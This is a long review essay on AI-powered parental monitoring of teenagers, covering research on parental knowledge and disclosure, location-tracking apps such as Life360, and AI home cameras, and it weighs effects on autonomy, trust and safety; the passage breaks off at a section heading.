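# AI-powered parental monitoring: evidence on teenagers' autonomy, family trust and safety

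## What parental monitoring is and how its effects are studied

Parental monitoring is what parents do to learn about, or keep track of, a child's activities, whereabouts and wellbeing. It includes asking a teenager where she is going, phoning a friend's mother and making a rule about calling home. Smartphones added digital tracking, in which a parent gets information from a device or an account without a conversation. Psychologists have studied the older kinds of monitoring since the 1950s, but they know much less about the newest kind, in which software scans what a teenager writes and selects what to report.

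Two parents are deciding whether to install a monitoring app on their 14-year-old daughter's phone. The app would show her location on a map. It would also use alert-based monitoring, in which software examines her messages and tells her parents only when it detects a possible danger, such as bullying, drug use or self-harm. The parents' main concern is safety, meaning whether she will come to less harm, or get help sooner, with the app than without it. They may also worry about her autonomy, meaning her growing capacity to run her own life and her sense that her choices are her own. And they may worry about trust, which includes both her belief that they are honest with her and their belief in what she tells them. The app could improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. For example, an alert might bring her help when she needs it but also persuade her to move her conversations to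 an app her parents cannot see.

### Where parents' knowledge comes from

In the late twentieth century, most researchers would have advised parents to monitor their teenagers closely. Many studies had linked good monitoring to less delinquency, and television advertisements gave the public the same advice. In *A Historical Overview of the Field*, Tilton-Weaver and Marshall trace the problem with those studies to their questionnaires. Researchers defined monitoring as something parents do, but most of them measured it by asking teenagers how much their parents really knew about where they went and what they did. Parents can know a great deal without asking any questions, so the answers didn't necessarily measure what parents did.

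In *Parental Monitoring* (2000), Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured what parents knew separately from three possible sources of that knowledge. These were disclosure, in which a teenager tells a parent things unprompted; solicitation, in which a parent asks the child or other people for information; and control, meaning rules that require a teenager to report, for instance by saying where she will be at night. Of the three, disclosure was most strongly linked to what parents knew, and also to less norm-breaking and less contact with the police. A 2001 article on the same research in a Swedish medical journal was titled *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent*.

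That title goes further than the data. The study was cross-sectional, meaning it measured everything at one time, so it cannot show what caused what. Lahey, Van Hulle and colleagues (2008) described another possible explanation, that the most delinquent teenagers may tell their parents least because they have the most to hide. Stattin and Kerr described the disclosure scale as a measure of voluntary disclosure, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one of its items asked about willingness to tell, and that other researchers later identified secret-keeping as part of what it measured. A low score may therefore just mean that a teenager is hiding something.

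Researchers then began following families over time. Stattin and Kerr's next project tracked everyone aged 10 to 18 in one Swedish municipality, and their parents, for five years, according to its final report to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation. It aimed to test whether teenagers' behaviour shapes parenting as well as the other way round. Other results, collected by Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, gave little support to surveillance. Among Swedish teenagers, parents' questions did not reduce either the choice of delinquent friends or those friends' influence, and in the younger age groups stricter reporting rules were associated with choosing more delinquent friends. In one American study, however, mothers' questions preceded falls in delinquency among young adolescents who had a lot of unsupervised time, and among those who doubted that their parents had a right to ask.

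Stattin and Kerr's argument that parents' knowledge is a poor measure of monitoring has held up well. Their study left the separate question of whether monitoring does any good more open than many readers supposed.

### The case that monitoring still matters

William Pelham, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, has led much of the work on that question. In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz‐Torres, Pelham and colleagues (2025) accept that most of what parents know comes from what teenagers disclose. They object to the later assumption that monitoring can affect a teenager only by first giving the parent information.

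A search found three studies that had tested how much of the association between monitoring and teenagers' behaviour passes through parents' knowledge. Each test estimates the link between monitoring and knowledge (*a*), the link between knowledge and behaviour (*b*), and the link between monitoring and behaviour with knowledge held fixed (*c*). The share that passes through knowledge is *ab* / (*ab* + *c*). The best of the three studies followed 780 pupils from rural communities, measuring monitoring in the autumn of sixth grade, knowledge the following spring and behaviour two years after that. For substance use, *a* was 0.29, *b* was −0.12 and *c* was −0.20, so knowledge carried about 15% of the association. For delinquency, it carried 34%. Across all three studies, the share ranged from 6% to 34%.

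These results are not quite enough to conclude that the other two-thirds or more is a protective effect of some other kind. The range is based on five tests, because Aks and colleagues gave no percentage where *ab* and *c* had opposite signs. The largest study, of 3,998 high-school students, had that pattern for substance use. At the same level of parental knowledge, students whose parents monitored more used more alcohol and drugs. The same result would appear if parents monitored more because they already suspected something.

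Deterrence is the most interesting way monitoring might affect teenagers without adding to what parents know. Aks and colleagues give the example of a parent who switches on location sharing but never opens the map. The parent learns nothing, but the teenager knows the parent could look and may avoid places where she would get into trouble.

Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2024) studied 4,503 Americans aged 11 to 15 in *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use?* They first tested the traditional explanation, that parents who monitor catch more drinking and drug use and punish it. They did not find support for this, as parents who monitored more were no more likely to know when their child had used a substance. They then asked the teenagers about times when they had planned to use a substance, or had the chance, but had not done so because their parents got in the way or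 would have found out. If the teenagers had used a substance on all those occasions, use in the sample would have been 1.4 times as common. Newswire's *Parents' Watchful Eye May Keep Young Teens From Trying Alcohol, Drugs* puts the actual past-month rate at 3.6%, so the hypothetical rate would be about 5%.

Both parts of this result are less certain than they look. A rate of 3.6% means roughly 160 users, a small group for testing whether monitoring helps parents find out. The deterrence figure depends on teenagers' own accounts of things they did not do. Pelham also cautioned that the participants were young and were not heavy users, and that punishment may matter more for teenagers with serious problems. The finding is still relevant to the family with the app, but it doesn't support installing the app in secret, because deterrence works only if the daughter knows about the monitoring. Deterrence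 also applies only to things she chooses to do, so it would not prevent her from being bullied.

*Theory for How Parental Monitoring Changes Youth Behavior*, also from Pelham's group, presents a wider theory with nine mechanisms. These fall into three groups: managing behaviour (including the expectation of punishment), influencing whom teenagers spend time with and what media they use, and strengthening the relationship between parent and teenager. Software can plausibly contribute to the first two. A location feed seems less likely to strengthen the relationship, although discussing whether to use one might.

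### Legitimate authority and autonomy support

How a teenager reacts to monitoring depends partly on what she thinks her parents are entitled to know. The developmental psychologist Judith Smetana has argued that teenagers divide their lives into domains and judge parental authority separately in each. They accept it fairly readily over prudential matters (health and safety) but resist it over personal matters such as friendships, tastes and private conversations. Families fight about issues that belong to both domains. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe research by Smetana and colleagues in which attempts to regulate what American teenagers saw as personal could lead them to resist the monitoring and try to undermine it.

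This theory is hard to apply to phones because they hold both safety information and private information. A map showing that a 14-year-old is not home at midnight concerns her safety, but the messages that explain why may be about a boyfriend, and she is likely to regard those as her own business.

Tilton-Weaver and a colleague tested part of this in an experiment. They gave American teenagers short stories that varied in how controlling the parents were and whether the matter was personal or prudential. Teenagers saw highly controlling parents as intrusive and thought the child mattered less to them. They judged the parents most harshly when the control was over personal matters. Because the researchers set the level of control, the result shows cause and effect, but only for opinions about fictional families.

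A Swedish study of real families by the same group had mixed results. Rules predicted later declines in both norm-breaking and self-esteem. More restrictive monitoring was associated with a growing feeling of being overcontrolled, which was in turn associated with more norm-breaking, more depressive symptoms and lower self-esteem. Overprotection, meaning more protection and control than the child's age and the real risks call for, may therefore reduce safety as well as autonomy.

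The alternative in this literature is autonomy support, which is parenting that encourages a teenager to make choices and explains the limits that remain. It comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people have basic needs for competence, connection with others and autonomy. Autonomy in this sense differs from independence, which a girl has if her parents leave her entirely alone. A girl who shares her location because she has heard the reasons and agrees with them is acting autonomously, even while her parents track her. Baudat and Van Petegem (2020) studied whether autonomy support changes how teenagers respond to their parents' questions, and concluded that the general climate in which parents ask has implications for whether teenagers disclose, keep secrets or lie. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall suspect that rules work better when parents and teenagers write them together, but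 they present this as a guess that should be tested.

Ying, Ma and colleagues (2015) surveyed 3,349 secondary-school pupils for *Parental Monitoring, Parent-Adolescent Communication, and Adolescents' Trust in Their Parents in China* and reported that more monitoring was associated with more trust. However, their monitoring scale had three parts, which correlated with trust at 0.52 (parental knowledge), 0.54 (the granting of autonomy) and −0.51 (negative control). (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that one measure tends to fall as the other rises.) Anyone who cites this study in favour of a tracking app is therefore relying on a measure that counts letting teenagers decide things as a form of monitoring. The study was also cross-sectional, meaning it measured everything at one point in time, so it can't show whether monitoring increases trust. Teenagers who already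 trust their parents presumably tell them more.

### How an AI monitor works

Most of this research concerns parents who ask questions and set rules. An AI monitor adds a series of automated steps between parent and teenager, and each step can fail separately.

Monitoring begins when an app, a school account or a camera collects a teenager's messages, searches, location, sound or video. How much it can collect depends on the permissions the phone's operating system allows and on which accounts the parents control. It does not capture anything the teenager does on a friend's tablet.

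Software then scores the data. The older method uses a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort items into categories such as "self-harm" or "harmless". It might give the message "I don't want to be here any more" a score of 0.7 out of 1 for self-harm. A newer method gives the text to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with a description of the dangers to look for. This model can take the surrounding conversation into account, so it may detect that the girl is writing from a dull party. Both methods produce an estimate based on words, and the software cannot independently check how she is.

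The system sends an alert when a message's score exceeds the alert threshold. The message above triggers an alert at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces missed cases, which are real dangers that trigger no alert, but increases false alarms, which are alerts about teenagers who are not in the danger named. Raising it does the reverse. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, can be low for rare dangers even when the classifier is good.

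The system then sends the parent an alert, which may contain the teenager's exact words, a short extract, or only a category and a time. A full transcript exposes private matters as well as the danger, but a label such as "possible self-harm" alone leaves a frightened parent without details.

The last step is the parent's response, and most of the possible benefit depends on it. A parent may talk to the girl, call a doctor, confiscate the phone, or ignore the alert because it is the fifth that week. Swedish studies that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite suggest that angry reactions do not help when teenagers disclose misconduct. There is no obvious reason anger would work better when parents learn of the misconduct from software, and in that case the teenager cannot even be given credit for telling them.

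A vendor claim is a seller's statement about how well its product detects danger or improves lives. It often takes the form of an accuracy figure, which covers how the app scores the content it captures and the threshold at which it sends an alert. The figure excludes content the app failed to capture and what the parent did after an alert. It also excludes effects that don't depend on alerts. For example, monitoring may deter a teenager from some behavior, or she may stop writing candidly to anyone.

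### Why surveys mislead, and what better designs add

The simplest way to judge a monitoring app is to compare teenagers who have one with teenagers who do not. *Parental Monitoring in the Digital Age* (2025), a review chapter in a Cambridge handbook, finds the evidence on whether monitoring of teenagers' media use works "limited and inconclusive". This is partly because such comparisons are weak.

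Parents monitor more when they are worried, and some deliberately invade their children's privacy for this reason. Teenagers who are already in trouble give parents more to worry about, so a survey could find more drug use among monitored teenagers even if a monitoring app were reducing it. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. It can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Dutch researchers who followed teenagers from age 13 to 16 found that parents relaxed their control as delinquency rose and teenagers disclosed less. In a survey taken at the end of that period, the least controlled teenagers would be the most delinquent, and a reader could easily blame the lack of control.

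Parents and teenagers also give different accounts of the same household. A father who asks about school every evening may consider himself attentive, while his daughter may not count it as asking. Teenagers can report drinking that their parents don't know about, but taking every measure from the teenager creates another problem. A girl who is furious with her parents that week may rate them low on knowledge, warmth and trust, which makes those measures correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Teenagers' reports about their friends are also biased, because teenagers tend to assume that their friends behave more like them than they really do.

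Following the same families over time removes part of the problem. In *Parental Knowledge/Monitoring and Adolescent Substance Use*, Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2022) surveyed 8,780 Americans aged about 10 to 15 up to seven times between May 2020 and May 2021. In the ordinary comparison between families, 6.4% of teenagers in the bottom tenth for monitoring reported recent substance use, against 2.4% in the top tenth. But those families also differed in many other ways, some of which correlated with monitoring as strongly as 0.49.

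The researchers therefore compared each family with itself. They subtracted each teenager's answers in the previous survey from their answers in the current one, which gave the change in monitoring and the change in substance use. Anything that stays constant between two surveys, such as the parents' education or the child's temperament, cancels out and cannot explain why the two changes go together. The strongest correlation between the earlier family differences and *changes* in monitoring was only 0.05.

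A small association remained. Among teenagers who had not been using anything, 2.3% started by the next survey if monitoring stayed the same, compared with about 2.7% if it fell by one standard deviation, a sizeable drop. Among those already using, 71% stopped by the next survey if monitoring stayed the same, compared with about 75% if it rose by one standard deviation.

That is better evidence than a single survey can give, and Pelham and colleagues reasonably say that it supports a causal link, but it does not establish the direction. A boy who starts drinking in March may also start skipping dinner and saying less about his plans that month, and the subtraction cannot show which came first. The findings are also hard to apply to apps, because two of the scale's four questions asked how often parents and children talked about the day's plans and how often they ate together, which no app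 supplies. The other two asked how often parents knew where the child was and whether the child could reach them.

A randomised trial deals with these difficulties more directly. Researchers assign the tool to families at random, so worried parents and troubled teenagers end up in both groups in about equal numbers, and later differences can be attributed to the tool. In 2022 Pelham and colleagues knew of no study that had randomly assigned families to different levels of monitoring. Such a study would be hard to arrange and ethically doubtful. It is easier to randomly assign families to receive a particular tool or kind of report. A trial of this kind measures the effect of being offered the tool, including in homes where nobody opens it, which is close to what the parents in the example need to know.

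Even in a trial, effects on serious harm are hard to detect because such harm is rare. At the 3.6% rate in Pelham's deterrence study, a group of 1,000 young teenagers would include about 36 recent users. A tool that prevented a tenth of that use would lower the count by three or four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Emergencies such as suicide attempts are rarer than drinking, so detecting an effect on them would require far more families. Trust and autonomy are easier to study in this respect because every teenager in a trial can answer questions about them.

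## Location tracking apps

Most research on digital tracking concerns location, which parents can now follow easily. Apple's Find My comes installed on iPhones, and Google's Family Link is a free app for supervising a child's account. Life360, a dedicated family app, had 107.7 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Bull's *Life360 Shares Fall 15% On Earnings* (2026). If the parents of the 14-year-old wanted location tracking without message scanning, they would probably use one of these three.

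### What a parent sees

A phone works out its position from satellite signals, nearby Wi-Fi networks and mobile masts, then sends that position to a server, which shows it on the parent's map. Life360 shares the map within a "circle", a private group whose members can see each other's locations. eSafety's *Life360*, a guide from Australia's online-safety regulator, also lists location history, help alerts, and notices when someone reaches or leaves home or school. The app sends these notices when the phone crosses a geofence, a boundary that the parent sets around an address. Free users get two days of history and two geofenced places. Find My and Family Link also show a live position and can send arrival alerts. Boston 25 News groups these apps with AirTags, small Apple trackers that a parent can put in a school bag.

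Life360 also offers crash detection, which the company says uses the phone's motion sensors to detect collisions at more than 25 miles per hour (Life360, 2026). The app first sends the user a message to check that they are all right. If they do not respond, it alerts their circle, and on the Gold and Platinum plans the company also sends emergency services. The app can also report speeding and phone use while driving. Researchers have tested this kind of in-car monitoring in randomised trials.

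All of these features track the phone, so the map doesn't show the girl's parents whether she has it with her or what she is doing. Kaitlin Tiches, a medical librarian at the Digital Wellness Lab of Boston Children's Hospital, argues in Scientific American's *How GPS Tracking of Teens 24/7 Impacts Parent-Child Relationships* that location apps therefore give parents a false sense of security.

### What Life360 claims about safety

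A Life360 arrival alert shows that the teenager's phone crossed a boundary. That is usually a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the teenager arrived safely, even though Life360 tells parents that with its alerts they will "know they got there safely".

Life360 makes stronger claims for crash detection. Its *Crash Detection & Emergency Dispatch* calls it "the lifesaving feature for every driver and passenger", and Life360 (2022) titled another page *Life360 Crash Detection saves lives*. The evidence on that page is three app-store reviews and an email. In one review, a parent describes a son thrown from a car in a remote area, with nobody able to call for help. If the account is accurate, the app may well have saved him. The other stories are weaker. One mother praises the service but mentions that her 17-year-old had phoned her a minute before Life360 did. A father took the company's call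 for telemarketing and declined it. Life360 chose these stories, and a family whose crash the app missed would have had no reason to send one in.

Life360 also publishes counts of detected collisions, but they are hard to reconcile. On the page that calls the feature lifesaving, it reports an average of 100 a day. In May 2026 the figure was over 2,000 a day, with the same threshold of 25 miles per hour. Growth in users cannot explain a twentyfold rise, since Life360 already advertised more than 66 million members when it had dispatched some 34,000 ambulances, and it passed 100 million monthly users only in 2026. The company may have started counting more countries or more free accounts, or the software may have become more sensitive, which would probably also produce more false alarms. The counts don't show what share of the alerts were correct or how many crashes the app missed. Life360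 acknowledges that the app misses some crashes and sends some false alerts, which sudden stops can trigger.

False alarms also affect people outside the family. In *Apple's Crash Detection*, Livermore Fire, an American fire department, asks iPhone owners to cancel mistaken crash alerts, because responders may otherwise search at length for an emergency that does not exist.

The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated in 2017 that advanced automatic crash notification could save between 360 and 721 lives a year. The estimate covered a class of notification systems, and NHTSA did not test family phone apps. Crash alerts can also work without a map for parents to watch, so the estimate has no bearing on whether parents should watch one.

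Life360's chief executive, Lauren Antonoff, called the company's 100 million monthly users "proof of the trust" that families place in it (Life360, 2026). The figure shows that people want the product, but it does not measure whether their children are safer.

### What happened to the location data

In December 2021 The Markup, an American news site, reported that Life360 was selling its users' precise locations to about a dozen data brokers, firms that collect and resell personal information. The next month Life360 said it would end most of these sales, but it kept an arrangement with Arity, a driving-data company owned by the insurer Allstate.

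Advertising has since become a large part of the business. In late 2025 Life360 still reported "data and partnership revenue", which included advertising (The Motley Fool, *Life360 shares down 10% despite record result and guidance upgrade*, 2025). This does not establish that the company was still selling people's precise movements. In the first quarter of 2026 Life360 (2026) earned $19.7 million from advertising, about 14% of its revenue, and Hopewell (2026), in *Why Life360 is more than just a tracking app company now*, described advertising as its fastest-growing source of income. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a technical comparison of parental control apps, listed software components from at least five outside companies in Life360's app, including Google's advertising service AdMob, but their presence does not show what data they received.

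The girl in the example might agree to let her mother see where she is and still object to an advertiser using the same information.

### Which parents track

*Digital Location Tracking of Children and Adolescents* (2024), a review by Davis and colleagues, found that between 33% and 69% of American families used location tracking, depending on the study. A later preprint, *Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers*, found that 76% of parents had tracking switched on and 34% checked it daily. Its sample was 2,736 American families with children aged 14 to 17, weighted to match the national population.

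*Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026), a Dutch study, is the most detailed so far. It surveyed 525 pairs of one teenager and one parent in October 2024. The teenagers were 11 to 18 years old, with an average age of 14, and about four in five of the parents were mothers. Parents reported how often they digitally checked their child's location, school records and bank account. Of all the parents, 65.7% checked location at least a few times a year, including about 26% who checked a few times a week and only 3.4% (18 parents) who checked a few times a day. Checking school records (96.4%) and bank accounts (90.1%) was more common.

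The researchers then looked at what went with more frequent tracking. These are the results for location:

| Measure | Who reported it | Association with location tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Overprotection | Parent | β = 0.18 |
| Overprotection | Teenager | β = 0.06 (not significant) |
| Parent sees the world as dangerous | Parent | r = 0.17 |
| Parent's separation anxiety | Parent | r = 0.13 |
| Parent's tendency to perceive threats | Parent | r = 0.13 |
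| Parent's intolerance of uncertainty | Parent | r = 0.10 |
| Parent's general anxiety | Parent | β = 0.03 (not significant) |
| Autonomy frustration | Teenager | β = −0.05 (not significant) |
| Depressive symptoms | Teenager | β = 0.07 (not significant) |
| Anxiety symptoms | Teenager | β = 0.00 (not significant) |

Here *r* is an ordinary correlation. A β of 0.18 means that tracking frequency was 0.18 of a standard deviation higher for each additional standard deviation of overprotection, with the other measures in the analysis held fixed. All these associations are small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation between families in how often parents track.

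Boele and colleagues conclude that frequent tracking may reflect parents' fears and need for control more than any problem in the teenager. The table fits this conclusion, except that they write that both parents and teenagers saw frequent trackers as more overprotective, when only the parents' answers showed this for location. The teenagers' answers showed it for school records and bank accounts. Anxious parents may rate themselves as both protective and watchful, while their teenagers may not connect the two. Boele and colleagues also cite Chase and colleagues, who found an association between location tracking and overprotective parenting in families with a child at college.

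The researchers had surveyed 175 other Dutch pairs in 2019. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found that parents tracked location considerably more often in 2024 (β = 1.47). If that coefficient is on the usual scale for this type of analysis, the odds of a parent being in a higher frequency category had roughly quadrupled. Teenagers had also become much more accepting of tracking (β = 2.61). The link with overprotection appeared in both years. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the two surveys covered different families and the first sample was small.

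The study was cross-sectional and used tracking questions that the researchers wrote themselves and had not validated. Parents estimated their own checking and may have understated it. The sample underrepresented teenagers in the lower school tracks, whose parents tracked them more.

### When teenagers accept it

Most of the Dutch teenagers had no objection to tracking, although about a quarter said location tracking was "not okay". The teenagers were more willing to let parents see their grades and bank balances than their location, which is roughly what Smetana's theory predicts if teenagers regard their whereabouts as more personal. This independent research roughly agrees with a survey cited by the vendor Life360, in which nearly 70% of teenagers were comfortable sharing their location with family.

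*Intimate surveillance of the ordinary* (Dereymaeker, De Leyn and colleagues, 2026) reports on 21 focus groups with 147 Belgian teenagers aged 13 to 16. Most shared their location with parents, friends or both and thought it was no big deal, but they expected people to follow certain rules. Only close, trusted people should have access, and they should not look all the time. A parent could check if a child was late, travelling alone or not answering the phone. Parents should also use the map to confirm what they already expected, such as the usual route home from school. The teenagers saw using it to check whether they had kept an agreement as controlling and a sign of distrust.

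Safety was the main reason the teenagers gave for sharing their location. Some had suggested it to their parents themselves, and others did it for a parent's sake, like the 15-year-old whose father could not sleep otherwise. Sharing was usually mutual between friends but mostly one-way with parents, and many of the teenagers could not see a parent's location.

When someone broke the rules, the teenagers' mildest response was to joke about it, such as by calling a friend or even a grandmother a "stalker". They readily stopped sharing their location with friends, but few felt free to do the same with a parent. Some deceived their parents instead. They left the phone at a friend's house and went out, or carried a second phone. Others disabled the internet connection so that Snapchat's map kept showing their last position, or invented a technical fault that they expected their parents to believe.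 They knew that being caught would badly damage trust, but described the deception as protecting their independence.

These tricks can also make teenagers less safe. A girl who has left her phone at a friend's house cannot use it to call for help, and her parents will look for her in the wrong place. The focus groups cannot show how common these tricks are, because the discussions took place in classrooms, where some teenagers may have exaggerated what they did and others may have kept quiet about it.

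A choice about tracking is apparently not routine even for adults. In the University of Michigan's Mott Poll of 1,542 American parents with children aged 18 to 25, about half tracked their child. Nearly all the trackers said the child knew, but fewer than half had offered a chance to decline, as Mostafavi reports in *When should parents stop tracking their kids' location?*

### Harmless, or hard to measure

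The Dutch survey found no reliable link between location tracking and teenagers' distress, and an earlier American study was similarly inconclusive. In *Digital location tracking*, Burnell, Andrade and colleagues (2023) studied 729 teenagers with an average age of 15, about half of whom reported tracking. Tracking was associated with more externalising problems (aggression and rule-breaking) and more drinking, but these links depended on whether the researchers used parents' or teenagers' reports and on how they analysed the data. Tracking was also linked to externalising problems and cannabis use among older teenagers and those who reported less positive parenting, but these links disappeared when the researchers corrected for having run many tests, some of which would produce a result by chance.

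These results could mean that ordinary location tracking does little harm. In the Dutch sample of 525 pairs, a simple correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so a strong overall link between tracking and depression would have been hard to miss. It is also plausible that tracking doesn't make teenagers unhappy when they don't mind it.

There is a good case for the other reading, that the surveys could not have detected the harms people worry about. Only 18 of the Dutch parents checked several times a day, so even if half of their children were miserable because of it, the sample average would hardly change. The analysis also looked for straight-line relationships, in which each step up in tracking goes with the same change in wellbeing. A straight line fitted to a curved pattern can come out flat, and the pattern in the American preprint was curved. Parents who checked about weekly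 had the most favourable profile, with more warmth and less conflict, while families at both extremes did worse. Teenagers whose parents checked several times a day had markedly more externalising problems.

Reverse causation could explain that last result, but the curve still shows why an average across all trackers can mislead.

The effects of tracking may also depend on the kind of family. *The association between parenting styles and location tracking among adolescents* (2026), based on a survey of 635 Israeli teenagers, found that authoritative parenting, usually defined as warm but firm, was associated with tracking through closer relationships, while authoritarian and permissive parenting were associated with it through overparenting. If tracking is benign in the first kind of family and harmful in the second, a survey that mixes them could find no overall effect. This explanation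 is speculative, but it fits what Burnell and colleagues found before they applied the correction.

The Dutch survey's questions were also fairly imprecise. For example, the autonomy scale asked teenagers whether most of what they do feels like something they have to do, and some might say yes because of homework alone. The survey did not measure trust or distinguish open from secret tracking. In a follow-up with 271 of the pairs, between 4% and 7% of teenagers, depending on what was tracked, believed their parents did not track them when the parents had said they did. In the preprint, open tracking was associated with better family functioning than covert tracking.

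The first reading is therefore probably right about occasional tracking that a teenager knows about and accepts, but there is much less reason to believe it holds for secret tracking or hourly checks by a parent.

Studies that follow families over time could settle more of this. Davis and colleagues called for them in 2024, and Boele and colleagues did so again in July 2026. No longitudinal or daily-diary study of parents tracking teenagers' locations appears to have been published in between. The preprint used only a single round of assessments from a cohort that researchers have followed for years. Pelham Lab's *Tracking Teens' Location Study* is piloting a better measure, which combines repeated surveys with screenshots of how long parents spend in the apps.

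Studies of location tracking should also measure parents' wellbeing. Boele and colleagues ask whether tracking calms worried parents or makes them worry more, and the Mott Poll suggests it can do both. Parents most often gave peace of mind as their reason for tracking, but a quarter of those who tracked said it sometimes made them more anxious than reassured.

### Whether tracking prevents harm

None of these studies recorded whether tracked teenagers suffered fewer injuries or got help sooner. The closest outcomes they measured were drinking and cannabis use, where the few associations linked tracking to more use but were not robust. Boston 25 News cites advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that parental monitoring can reduce risky behaviour, but also reports that psychologists warn that constant digital tracking is different from healthy monitoring.

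Many of the Belgian teenagers laughed at the idea that a kidnapper would let them keep their phone, and they pointed out that a dot that had stopped moving on the map could mean anything. The teenagers accept tracking only if their parents rarely look, but parents who rarely look are unlikely to notice an emergency. Dereymaeker and colleagues use the term "connective safety" for the hope of protection that remains despite these doubts. This feeling has some value, particularly for a girl walking home in the dark, but it is not evidence that tracking protects teenagers.

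Crash detection and help buttons avoid this difficulty because nobody has to be watching. They are also the easiest features to test. Life360 presumably records when it detects each collision and when it calls for an ambulance. Independent researchers could match those times to emergency-call records to find out how often the app called first, and by how many minutes.

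## AI cameras in the home

A home camera films a teenager directly, whereas a location app tracks only their phone. Until recently, home cameras gave parents little they could use, because they produced hours of footage and frequent "motion detected" alerts. Google and Amazon now sell AI features that generate written descriptions of the footage, which parents can search or read at the end of the day.

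### What the cameras report

According to Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), owners of the Amazon brand's cameras can name up to 50 faces for the software to recognize. Alerts then read "Mom at Front Door" instead of "A person is at your door". Google's Nest cameras use a similar library of familiar faces.

The software also describes what people are doing. Amazon (2025) gives the example "Two people are peering into a white car in the driveway". Descriptions from Google's version, Gemini for Home, can also mention sounds. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* lists sounds such as footsteps, breaking glass and screaming or crying, but not speech.

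Parents can then ask questions about the recorded video. *Gemini for Home*, Google's launch announcement from autumn 2025, includes the sample question "What time did the kids get home?" Amazon had already advertised Ring's video search as a way to find out "what time your kids arrived home from school". Google's top plan lets users search 60 days of video, and Ring offers up to 180 days (Ring, 2026).

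Every evening Google also sends a Home Brief, a summary of what the cameras recorded that day. Google's sample includes "Diana walked by" and "Sergei walked a dog", and describes an unidentified person as "someone in a white T shirt". Ring owners can ask Amazon's assistant for a similar summary, according to Amazon's *Set Up Smart Home Camera Features with Alexa+*. Ring can also alert owners to unusual events, once its software has learned what is normal in that home. If a girl always comes home alone, the first afternoon she brings somebody with her might count as unusual.

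These features spread quickly in 2026. In June Apple added descriptive alerts to its own camera service (Prospero, 2026, *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*). The same month Google extended spoken searches of live video beyond the United States to all the countries it supports (Droid Life, 2026). In November Ring launched a wheeled camera and a flying one that patrol the house "while you're out" (Henderson, 2026, *Ring quietly launches robots to secure your smart home*), though a 14-year-old is often at home then.

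### What the makers promise

Google tells buyers to "Feel confident knowing what's going on in and around your home". Ring says its cameras "don't just record—they understand", which it calls the difference between passive monitoring and active protection. Both illustrate these promises with examples, but neither offers data on whether children in homes with the cameras are safer.

Smaller security firms address parents of teenagers directly. *Home Security for Parents*, written by Gray (2026) for the company Frontpoint, presents home security as a way to "stay connected" with teenagers who want more freedom. SimpliSafe's *Keeping Teenagers Safe at Home* says more bluntly that outdoor cameras can "help catch your teenager sneaking out", and adds that if the teenager knows where the camera is, "This may require some out-smarting!" This is hard to reconcile with SimpliSafe's advice that parents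 talk to their teenagers about honesty and trust.

### Teenagers' views of a camera at the front door

The most direct study of teenagers and home cameras predates these products by more than a decade. In *Intruders Versus Intrusiveness*, Ur, Jung and Schechter (2014) interviewed 13 teenagers and 11 parents about internet-connected locks and cameras at the entrance to the home. They asked for reactions to different versions of the system's audit log, which records who came or went and when. All the parents wanted the log to include photographs, while most of the teenagers preferred text only or no log at all.

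The disagreement makes sense because a photograph can reveal more than a line of text. A father might read that his daughter came in at 11.40 pm, but a picture may also show who was with her and whether she had been crying.

In a follow-up online study, 19 other parents chose settings for a lock and camera that they thought might be installed in their own homes. All 19 chose to monitor their children, through either unrestricted access to the log or real-time notifications. Because these parents believed the system might be real, their choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. But with only 19 parents, even if the sample had been random, the result would be compatible with about one parent in seven declining to monitor. The study also ended once the parents had chosen their settings, so it doesn't show how often they would have checked on their children or how their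 children would have responded.

As one compromise, Ur and colleagues suggested letting parents look up the log on a website without sending them notifications, so a parent would need a reason to check.

The teenagers in this study who preferred text in 2014 had in mind a list of entries and exits, so their preference doesn't show that teenagers would welcome today's written descriptions. An AI description can include what a girl is carrying, what she is doing and who is beside her, which is much of what made the photographs objectionable, and the video is still there as well.

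Cranor, Durity and colleagues interviewed 10 teenagers and 10 parents at about the same time, mostly about phones and possessions. Both groups generally agreed that teenagers need some privacy and that respecting it shows trust and fosters independence. But the parents commonly felt that none of their children's possessions should be exempt from monitoring. Parents who value their teenager's privacy may therefore still turn on every feature of a home camera.

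### Research on other devices and other people

Nobody appears to have published a later study of teenagers who live with a home camera. The nearest research with young participants concerns smart speakers. *Privacy by Voice* (2026), a study of how Canadian youth protect their privacy when using voice assistants, cites earlier work to note that parents control the settings in many households, so young people can feel pressure to follow household norms even when their own privacy concerns differ. This plausibly applies to shared cameras too, but it is an observation about who controls the device, not a measurement of any effect on trust.

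For *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), researchers talked to younger children about the smart speakers in their homes. Some of the children said they would behave differently if relatives or strangers could see what they had asked. They did not realise that others in their household might already be able to. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Yip and colleagues in which children seemed to welcome parental monitoring as long as the system made it clear that parents had access. Teenagers may well feel differently, since they have more to keep private.

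*Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) showed adults fictional products, including a "Curfew Detector" that tracks a child's movements in and out of the bedroom and the house. Several parents saw it as a way to keep children safe. One parent found another product, the "Remote Chaperone", useful but said that "kids or teenagers might really hate that". This is a parent's guess, and teenagers themselves might react differently.

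### How a summary differs from footage

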